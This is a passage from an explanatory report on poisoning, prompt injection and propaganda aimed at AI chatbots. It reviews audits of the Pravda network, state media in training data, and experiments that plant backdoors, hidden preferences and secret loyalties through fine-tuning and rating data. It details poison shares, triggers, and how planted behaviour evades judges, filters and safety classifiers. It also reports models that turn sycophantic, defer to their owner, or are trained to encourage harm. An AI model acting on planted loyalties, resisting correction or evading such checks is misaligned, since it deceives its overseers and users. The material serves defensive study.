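A similar episode involved Qwen, another Chinese model. The technology news site The Stack reported that Pliny had got Qwen to produce obscene rap lyrics. Some observers called this poisoned training data, though Pliny had not. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, attributed the lyrics to Qwen's search tool. He said a key phrase led the tool to Pliny's GitHub page, and the lyrics entered the context from there. That would make it a prompt injection, with no change to the weights. His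 explanation concerns Qwen and does not refute the claim about R1, but it shows that a chatbot can appear to have a backdoor when it has only read a web page.

Researchers could test the claim because DeepSeek has released R1's weights. They could run the model offline and try the phrase. If it still worked, web search could not be the cause. They could then try similar phrases that had never been online, and try the original phrase on models trained before anyone published it. If those attempts worked equally well, the phrase would be an ordinary jailbreak. DeepSeek could also search its training data for the planted text, although finding the text would not prove that it had caused the behaviour.

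The Souly and Hu teams could make much firmer claims because they knew exactly what they had added to the training data. Hu's team also trained clean models for comparison, and these never issued the planted command. A transcript of R1 breaking its rules is weak evidence of poisoning, and the claim should be treated as unproven unless someone can rule out the other explanations.

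## Is propaganda on the web already changing what chatbots say?

The Pravda network, a set of about 150 pro-Russian websites, published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. Several audits have since tested whether such material appears in chatbots' answers, with results ranging from 5% to 71%.

### The Pravda network

The network launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. They do so in dozens of languages, under names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com.

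Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, while the Russian state broadcaster RT's site had an estimated 14.4 million visits. The network's 67 channels on the messaging service Telegram averaged 43 followers.

The American Sunlight Project therefore suggested that the network publishes for web crawlers and search tools in the hope that chatbots will repeat its claims, which it called "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers cautiously described this as a "potential intent", whereas NewsGuard says it has confirmed the aim. The network's use of search engine optimisation (techniques for ranking higher in search results) fits the theory. But copying articles automatically is cheap, so a contractor might also produce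 millions of them to impress its client.

The evidence of intent is better for another organisation, the Social Design Agency, a Kremlin-linked contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents leaked from the agency. One proposal for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages and at least 100 edits a month to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. The documents show that Russian contractors want to influence chatbots, though a proposal is weak evidence that the method works.

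### Why two audits disagreed

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a rate of 5%.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
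|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that cited a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

Only a third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral questions. Another third assumed the false claim was true and asked for details, and the rest imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, which makes it hard to work out how much the wording affected the results.

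One example suggests that the wording of the question mattered. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Six of the ten chatbots said he had banned Donald Trump's social network, although he had not and it was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no answers to that question citing a Pravda site. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot can repeat a claim without citing a site. Wording also can't explain all the false answers, since four of the ten chatbots said yes even when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump.

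The results also depended on which chatbots were tested. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed false claims in 13.5% of its answers, while the other three chatbots averaged about 2%.

The two audits' findings are much closer on how often chatbots cited the network. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 citations, all in response to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Their three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover, and see little sign of successful grooming.

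The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. A network that publishes millions of articles will be the main source on some obscure subjects whether or not it chose them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but argue that if the Pravda network were doing so, it would concentrate on obscure stories, which it doesn't. Their results are good evidence against the stronger claim that volume alone had changed chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects.

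### What the 2026 audits add

Newer audits also get very different results depending on the questions used. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test run with NewsGuard's researchers, using 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some of the AI summaries above search results needed more caution.

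The Global Disinformation Index, a research group, deliberately asked chatbots about data voids. Its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers included a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

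For example, GDI asked chatbots whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. NewsGuard's 2025 scoring might have counted that answer as misinformation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Asking each question only once can therefore easily give an audit an unrepresentative answer.

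The British think tank Demos tested five models on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Euronews (2026) describes as a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. Miller's *AI Manipulation* reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the foundation's claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) adds that 52% rebutted the claims and 31% used them without mentioning their origin. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories, but says Demos did not show that Russia had rigged the sites for AI models.

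These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users get false answers, because the auditors picked questions about known falsehoods. When journalists at the German broadcaster NDR asked 30 questions, chatbots cited the Pravda network for only two, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Channel 24's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports at least 300,000 visits from chatbots to Russian state and pro-Kremlin sites in the last quarter of 2025, compared with hundreds of millions by other routes.

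### State media in training data

The audits mostly tested chatbots that can search the web, so they reveal little about what the models learned in training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, with China as their main case.

Researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for documents that shared five-word sequences with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 24% matched.

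Much of this text had spread beyond official sites. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart describes the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) examined a different collection and counted only pages on state outlets' own websites, which made up 0.2% of the Chinese text. Copies on other sites probably account for much of the difference.

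Companies rarely disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models by giving them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3–10% of these phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web. The models had evidently trained on the wording, though perhaps from copies of the original text.

To test whether such text changes answers, the team further pretrained an open-weight model, Llama-2-13b, on it. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese about China's leaders and politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect, so the language alone wasn't responsible. This is strong evidence that state media can shift a model's answers, but it probably overstates the effect in commercial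 models. The team trained Llama on these documents last, whereas a developer normally mixes them with vast amounts of other text and then does post-training.

Commercial models' answers also differed by language. Nine people compared answers to the same questions without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, against about 50% if there had been no difference. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models were generally more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. Messing, a co-author, repeated the work with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

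Such a correlation can't establish that state newspapers caused the difference. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points to another influence, Russian law, which suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as LGBT rights and leaves web text one-sided even where no state outlet wrote it. Developers' moderation rules also vary by region, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes. Adapting a model to a country's language doesn't reliably give it that country's politics. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four models built on the same base and found that the Ukrainian-oriented one resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly.

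State media made up 0.2–0.6% of English pages in each web crawl that Li and colleagues examined, but the share was much higher in some other languages, including Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%). These figures include independent public broadcasters as well as propaganda outlets. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets without editorial independence rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking crawlers, so reputable newsrooms that protect their work from AI companies may be increasing propaganda's share of crawled pages. The 39% and 93% figures use a 2025 classification that counts the US-funded Voice of America as lacking editorial independence. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

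### Was it the training, the search or the question?

A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training, found it through a search, or accepted a premise in the question. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one while keeping the others the same.

To test how search results might affect answers, Li and colleagues asked four older models, including GPT-4o, 720 questions about disputed territories and varied the documents the models received. State-media articles reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source, increased it in 2 and made no difference in 6. Answers in different languages diverged more when the articles came only from outlets of the country whose language the question was in than when the articles came from every country claiming the territory. Because the model and questions stayed the same, the documents must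 have caused the changes. The experiment does not show how often a real search would select such articles.

A citation is weaker evidence that propaganda changed an answer. GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, which reduced the number of answers drawing on them from 30 of 34 to one. About as many answers agreed with the false claim as before, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that blocking has no effect, and Claude may have found the same claims elsewhere. A missing citation also proves little, because one of Claude's two ways of searching produced no citations.

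Researchers can test for training effects by turning off search and asking about claims old enough to have been in the training data. They still need a comparison such as Waight and colleagues' retrained Llama, because a model without search may just be agreeing with the question. Claims too recent to have been in the training data can help show the effects of search. For example, Claude quoted a report about Volnoye dated 19 July 2026, which its search had found.

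The effect of the question's wording is the easiest to test. An auditor can ask the same chatbot both "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", then ask a similar leading question about a ban that nobody has alleged. If the chatbot accepts the invented ban as often as the Truth Social ban, Russian websites are probably not the reason it accepts the Truth Social claim.

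Auditors also have to rule out restrictions imposed by the chatbot's operator. Channel 24's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes a January 2026 audit in which Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, first answered that Russia was responsible for the Bucha massacre, then replaced that answer with a refusal. The model had produced the accurate answer, so neither its training nor the web explains the refusal. The same audit reported that DeepSeek-V3 supported Russian propaganda in 29% of its Russian-language answers, but that is only two of seven.

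### Is this a security failure?

The Pravda network publishes web pages that AI companies choose to read, so it doesn't need a stolen password or a software flaw. Newspapers, lobby groups and businesses also publish to persuade, and Miller counts more than 50 companies that sell help with getting content into chatbots' answers. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that Waight and colleagues suspect the effects they found are a by-product of how developers train models, rather than the result of a direct attempt at manipulation. On this view, developers have a problem with the quality of their sources. Alyukov and colleagues add that exaggerating foreign manipulation can reduce trust in good journalism and increase support for repressive laws.

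The opposite answer is that an attack doesn't require a break-in. Someone can take down a server by flooding it with ordinary requests, and security teams treat that as an attack. Graf and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can do no more than any other web user, but they call the result poisoning because the attacker intends to change what a model says. Viginum concluded that the Pravda network met its criteria for "foreign digital interference". Publishing propaganda isn't lawful everywhere, either. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, Latvia's media regulator has restricted domains linked to Russian state-controlled media, and its decisions apply across the EU.

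Deception is a better test than access for whether influence on an AI system is an attack. A state newspaper publishing under its own name gives developers a fair chance to decide how much of it to use. A network that presents one government's claims as the work of 150 separate news sites attacks the system's integrity, even if every page is legal, because it tries to take that chance away and so secretly changes what the system reads.

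By this standard, the political group could post its pamphlets on its own website, but spreading them across a hundred fake local newspapers would be an attack.

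## What can someone do who reaches fine-tuning data or user feedback?

A hundred fake newspapers would supply only a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining text. Post-training uses far less data, and some of it comes from contractors, public datasets and users' ratings. If the political group could reach that data, it might change a model with much less effort.

### What Tay repeated and what it learned

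Microsoft withdrew Tay, its 2016 Twitter chatbot, because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Tay would repeat whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me", and many of its worst posts were repetitions. Those posts are not evidence that Tay had learned anything, though people often cite it as proof that users can corrupt a chatbot by talking to it.

Other posts were not copied from a user's message. Vincent (2016) reported in The Verge that when somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay could have learned this from users or from the public online data that Microsoft had partly built it from. Microsoft said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, but it did not describe the vulnerability and does not appear to have published how Tay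 updated itself. NIST's description of the case as poisoning is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour Tay learned from its attackers.

Developers now usually collect conversations and ratings first and decide later which to train on. That gives them time to remove bad material, if they can recognise it.

### Why one example counts for more

Fine-tuning datasets can be so small that a few examples make up a noticeable share. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on datasets of 171,000 tokens, of which ten poisoned examples made up about 3,000, or 1.8%. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining data contained 140 times as much text but made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

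Fine-tuning examples also resemble the way people use the model. Each one pairs a request like the economist's with the reply the model is trained to give, whereas a web page about pensions affects her answer only indirectly.

Post-training is also the last stage of training, so it can weaken what a model learned earlier. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, ordinary instruction tuning removed most of a preference planted in pretraining. Someone who can write instruction-tuning examples influences the model at this later stage, when less training remains that could undo the result.

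Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check post-training data less strictly than web text, because companies expect attacks on public data and may underestimate the threat from their own insiders. Banerjee and Aarne offer no measurements of this, and companies seldom describe their checks.

Several kinds of people can reach the data, with very different amounts of control.

| Who | What they could change | What limits them |
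|---|---|---|
| Employees who work on training | Any examples or ratings their permissions cover | Logs, colleagues' reviews and the risk of prosecution |
| Annotation contractors | The answers and ratings assigned to them | Each handles a small share, and others may rate the same items |
| Data suppliers | Whole batches before delivery | The customer's own checks |
| Authors of public datasets | Everything in the datasets they publish | A developer has to choose the dataset |
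| Users | Their prompts and ratings | The supplier has to train on them |

The contractor's borrowed login puts the group in the last row unless his work includes writing or rating examples. An intruder at a company like Mercor could reach the third row. The fourth row requires no break-in, because many organisations fine-tune an open-weight model on datasets they download from public sites. The group could publish a useful-looking collection of question-and-answer pairs on social policy and wait for somebody to use it.

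### How coordinated ratings could shift a model

Developers commonly use ratings in two steps. They first train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, so that its scores fit the choices people made. A standard formula turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

They then train the chatbot to give answers with higher scores.

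Suppose 1,000 users have compared two summaries of a pension reform and split evenly, so the two summaries have equal scores. The group then adds 100 votes for the summary it likes. The count becomes 600 to 500, and the scores that best fit these votes differ by ln(600/500), or about 0.18. If only 20 users had compared the summaries and split evenly, the same 100 votes would make the count 110 to 10 and the difference about 2.4.

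The effect of a gap on the chatbot depends on a setting called β, which controls how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. If training ran to its theoretical limit, the result would be

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

With β at 0.1, a gap of only 0.18 would multiply the odds of the model producing the group's summary rather than the other by about six. Real training usually stops well short of that limit. A reward model also learns from comparisons on many subjects, so its scores for one pair of summaries depend on more than the votes on that pair. Still, a campaign would be most likely to succeed on a subject that few other people rate.

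Sincere ratings have already helped change the behavior of a widely used model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes weakened the signal holding flattery in check. There was no attacker and the ratings came from a very large number of users, so the episode is good evidence that ratings matter but weak evidence that a small group could steer them.

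Banerjee and Aarne describe how a group might try to influence a model without breaking into the company, by getting it to produce slanted answers and then rating those answers highly. Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) tested a similar attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, with a single attacker who could only send prompts and rate the replies. After further training on the ratings, the model was more likely to give the planted answers even in conversations without the attacker's prompts. The planted material included invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news.

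That experiment shows that this method can work once a developer accepts the ratings for training, but not how many of those ratings a company would accept if it removed suspicious accounts and limited how much any one person could contribute. No public evidence suggests that anyone has altered a commercial chatbot this way.

### How much preference data an attacker needs

Preference data consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Someone who can edit the pairs has more control than a user, who can only rate what the model writes. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned pairs to two widely used preference datasets. Poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data were enough to make the resulting models mention a chosen person or company favourably or unfavourably.

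Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. They had to corrupt about 5% to get the backdoor into the chatbot itself. Training the chatbot with the reward model evidently weakened the attack, so an attack that corrupts a reward model may still fail to change the model people use.

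In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 1–5% is 1,000 to 5,000 corrupted pairs. One annotator would have trouble producing that many unnoticed, but a supplier could deliver them in a single batch. The group could not plausibly supply 1% of the ratings for a chatbot with millions of users, but it might do so for a small organisation that fine-tunes its own model on staff feedback.

### Ten examples in a thousand

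Attackers may need fewer examples if they can write the answers a model learns to imitate. Sun and colleagues tested this on 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model include a particular year, animal, place or name in one kind of creative writing, such as poetry. No trigger phrase was needed, because a request for that kind of writing was enough to set off the behavior.

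In the poetry tests, the planted item appeared in 38.8% of poems on average, but the rate depended heavily on how the researchers designed the poison. With the most effective design for each model, the item appeared in more than 70% of poems for 11 of the 12 models, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Naming the item five times instead of once in each poisoned example roughly doubled the success rate. The attack worked less often with longer answers, succeeding 34% of the time at 100 words and 12% at 1,000 words.

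The change had little visible effect on the models' other behavior. The planted item appeared in about 0.5% of answers to unrelated requests, and scores on three standard tests differed from the original models' by one percentage point on average. Larger models were not reliably safer.

These results would worry a small organisation more than a large developer. None of the 1,000 ordinary examples asked for the kind of writing that the attack targeted, so there were no clean examples of it to counteract the ten poisoned ones. If the institute fine-tuned a model on several hundred of its own pension summaries, ten poisoned ones would probably have less effect. The models also trained on the same small dataset for up to six rounds. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the attack could make a model slant an argument, which is much harder than making it mention a name.

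In their main tests, they trained the models to predict only the answers. They also found that training them to predict the requests as well substantially reduced the attack's success.

*CORDYCEPS* (Shao, Fleming and Baluta, 2026) used poisoned data to teach models to recognise hidden instructions in sentences that look like ordinary statements of fact. An attacker could then direct the model by putting such a sentence on a web page that the model reads. A filter that looks for commands would miss the sentence. The attack combines data poisoning with prompt injection.

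Shao and colleagues tested five models, mostly with 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. With only 1% poisoned, the attack kept about 90% of its effectiveness. It still succeeded up to 93% of the time after defences against backdoors and up to 98% after defences against prompt injection. Deleting the web page would end one attack, but the model could still follow the next hidden instruction. The poisoned examples have to teach the model a code, so a person reading them might notice something odd, but the defender in this study checked the data only with automated tools that look for unusual examples.

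Developers also fine-tune their safety filters. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Bowers et al. (2026) in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens a model's conversations. The classifier otherwise worked almost as well as before, so testers looking for weaknesses could easily have missed the backdoor.

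### Poison that contains nothing to find

A simple backdoor leaves its trigger in the fine-tuning data as plain text, so an inspector can look for it. Three experiments suggest that data can change a model even when each example looks harmless.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made the first of these discoveries in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then used the rest to fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and 60% afterwards. Malicious tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even when the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

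The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A short calculation makes the reason clearer. Let both start with weights θ, and let the teacher's preference come from a small change d, so that its weights are θ + d. For any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

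s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size. Multiplying this movement by the teacher's change gives

s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and will usually move towards it, whether the inputs concern owls or numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its J would differ and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version, and in their experiments the preference generally failed to pass between models with different bases.

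This condition makes the method much less useful to an outsider. The political group could meet it for an open-weight model by downloading a copy. For a closed commercial model, the group would need a teacher built on the developer's own base model.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attack can exploit what a model infers from its examples. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. No single detail was harmful or identified him, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly malicious. Similar effects can occur by accident. Training on outdated bird names made a model act as though it were living in the nineteenth century, and it named the electric telegraph as an important recent invention.

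In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. In the first film, which is set in 1984, the robot is a killer. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, its goals became murderous. The training data contained neither that date nor those goals, so searching it for either would have found nothing.

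These attacks depend on associations the model already has, so they are hard to direct at a chosen goal. A famous film provides a villain and a date that the model already knows. No such film exists about the group, so it would have to find another widely known pattern that led a model to favour its pension policy.

### Why a fully informed judge missed the poison

The need for a shared base model no longer protects developers against every attack of this kind. In February 2026, Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported in *Phantom Transfer* that a hidden preference could pass between unrelated models. They used a teacher model that favoured a particular target to write short answers to ordinary requests, then removed any answer that seemed to refer to the target. They fine-tuned four student models from different developers on the remaining answers, which included a temperature conversion and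 a one-line explanation of a software term.

They measured the effect by asking each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or religion. Models trained on comparable clean data almost never named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on answers written by Google's Gemma 3, and how little the defences helped.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | After filtering by an informed judge | After another model reworded every answer | Poisoned examples the judge caught |
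|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 1.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 2.3% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 5.8% |

The judge was a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, given a full description of the attack, including the target. It did much better on older attacks. For instance, it caught every example in Betley and colleagues' Hitler dataset, whose details look suspicious to someone who knows what to look for.

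The judge failed partly because of the experiment's design. Draganov and colleagues had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove every answer in which it detected favouritism, so the later filter was searching data that the same model had cleared. A real attacker could do this too, so the experiment is a fair test of a defence the attacker can predict. It is weaker evidence about how a different or more capable judge would perform.

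Other defences avoided this problem but still gave limited protection. Rewording the answers reduced the effect for every target in the table, but only the effect for Stalin fell below 40%. The researchers also trained a small classifier on actual poisoned examples, which an ordinary defender would not have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin when used as a filter for GPT-4.1 Mini, but left the other three preferences at 34–56%.

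The attack needs far more control over the data than the one in *PoisonForge*. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned. In tests with mixed data, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Unlike a single annotator, a data supplier or the creator of a popular dataset could control that much of the data. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything, or whether a model that names Reagan as its favourite president also slants its answers about his policies.

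The strength of the effect also varied widely between models. In further tests, the same method made Qwen3 name Reagan 96% of the time, but Gemma 4 did so only 6% of the time. An attacker who couldn't test the developer's model in advance would not know how strong the effect would be.

### From a backdoor to a secret loyalty

If the group planted a backdoor, the model might praise the group whenever a request mentioned pension reform. A model with a broad secret loyalty to the group would also recognise opportunities to help it that nobody had planned for. If asked to suggest witnesses for a parliamentary inquiry, it might include a sympathetic academic. It might also leave the group's name out of a report if mentioning it would arouse suspicion.

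In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that inclined them toward such acts. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, no more than 2.5% of those where the user's views didn't fit, and no more than 1% of those about a different politician.

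This behaviour is more flexible than a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and it took much more training. An ordinary backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took a dataset of about 60,000 conversations. The model also had to learn when not to act. A version trained without examples of restraint showed the same loyalty to other politicians in 19% of tests.

Diluting the poisoned data did little to prevent the loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger kept the amount of poisoned data roughly constant and added clean conversations until it made up only 3–12% of the total, the models still showed the loyalty in 56–65% of suitable conversations. The opposite happened in *Phantom Transfer*. One possible reason is that clean conversations rarely involve users with such extreme views, so they don't teach the model to behave differently in those cases. In *Phantom Transfer*,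 the clean and poisoned answers responded to similar everyday requests, so training on the clean answers directly counteracted the poisoned ones.

The loyalty was much easier to find in the training data than a subtle preference, because the poisoned conversations openly showed a model encouraging harm. A monitoring model read 100 conversations from each diluted dataset and gave three to seven of them its highest rating for concern. Between 33% and 71% of those were poisoned. The samples are small, but finding even one poisoned conversation would give a developer reason to investigate the rest.

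Lamerton and Roger call their result a narrow loyalty. The researchers chose the politician, the circumstances and the kind of response, and the model made no long-term plans. The loyalty was less reliable outside the test conversations. When an automated auditor with full information about the loyalty tried to provoke it, the three main models showed it in 40–50% of conversations. A copy of the smallest model without the loyalty training gave similar-looking replies in 70%, so some of that behaviour may have come from the auditor's leading prompts.

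No published experiment has shown a model that looks for its own opportunities to help someone, chooses suitable actions and hides its purpose over a long period. Kwon and colleagues say it is an open question whether current methods could create one. A commenter on the blog post *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* objects to using Betley and colleagues' work as evidence on this question, arguing that imitating Hitler or favouring a country is very different from planning strategically on someone's behalf.

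The 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty would be catastrophic only if the model acquired the loyalty the attacker intended, hid it from the developer, and had enough ability and access to act on it. The essay considers the first condition nearly met, partly because the loyalties planted in the two experiments did not spread into unrelated behaviour. This overstates the evidence. Lamerton and Roger needed thousands of counterexamples to keep the loyalty narrow, and in *Phantom Transfer* models trained to favour Catholicism also named other forms of Christianity. Neither experiment tested a broad goal, which would give the model many more ways to learn something the attacker did not intend.

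A planted loyalty would also have to survive any later training. The essay suggests that an attacker might teach the model to resist correction, or plant the loyalty at the very end of training. But developers keep updating their models after release, so training has no fixed end.

Banerjee and Aarne gave a different reason for doubt. They said models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone else. That reason has weakened since the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents worked together without a human attacker directing them. The agents showed some of the abilities a model would need to secretly serve someone, although they weren't doing so themselves.

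In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. According to Kwon and colleagues, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, a model can start favouring its owner without anyone tampering with the training data, so unusual deference to one person isn't proof that somebody planted it.

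## Which access controls would stop unauthorised changes?

Access controls can stop attackers from adding a sentence to a system prompt, a pamphlet to a document store or poisoned examples to a training set by refusing changes from anyone without permission to make them. Because they check who is making a change rather than what it contains, they can block a poisoned example that no reader would recognise as poisoned. They can't protect against text that a developer chooses to collect from the public web.

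### Limiting what a borrowed login can do

The political group got into the institute's model because other people could use the contractor's password. Individual credentials (one account per person) and multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, are meant to prevent this. The type of second factor matters because the contractor wants to help the group. He can read out a six-digit code over the phone, but he can't do that with a hardware key, a small device that the user connects to the computer. If he lends the key for the weekend, he loses his own access. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 security and AI experts about protecting model weights. It lists multi-factor login and limits on account sharing among the most basic measures, and hardware keys for sensitive work one step higher. These measures don't stop the contractor from logging in himself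 and typing what the group tells him to.

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its owner's job requires. It limits the damage an attacker can do after getting in. The intruder who planted instructions in Amazon's coding assistant succeeded because a token had more permissions than necessary.

For integrity, the most useful way to apply this rule is to separate permission to use the model from permission to change anything. The contractor needs to ask questions, but probably doesn't need to upload files and certainly doesn't need to edit the system prompt. The institute also has to look for write access that the software grants automatically, either because it saves what users type to stored memory or because the supplier trains on conversations.

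An institution can also isolate its suppliers, giving each one separate accounts and machines with no route into the institution's other systems, so that a break-in at a supplier doesn't spread. After the Mythos Preview intrusion, Anthropic said it had found no compromise beyond the vendor's environment, which is what good isolation would produce. But that environment included access to the model, so isolation could not stop the intruders from using it.

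Institutions should close accounts when a contract ends and cancel keys after a theft, so that old or stolen credentials don't stay useful for months. Cancelling a stolen key may still be too slow, since the intruders in Moore's test of inference providers tried some stolen keys within hours. An institution also can't cancel a key that it doesn't know is missing. Keys that expire automatically after a short time stop working even if nobody notices the theft.

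### Approving, recording and checking changes

Two-person approval means a change takes effect only after a second authorised person agrees to it. It protects against a single dishonest employee, a careless one, or a stolen login. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for deploying a new model and modifying training data. They also recommend it for updating the filters that screen the data, because someone who weakens a filter can let poisoned examples through later without touching the data. System prompts need the same protection because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, a malicious prompt could contain the phrase that triggers a backdoor already in the model's weights.

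The benefit depends on the second person:
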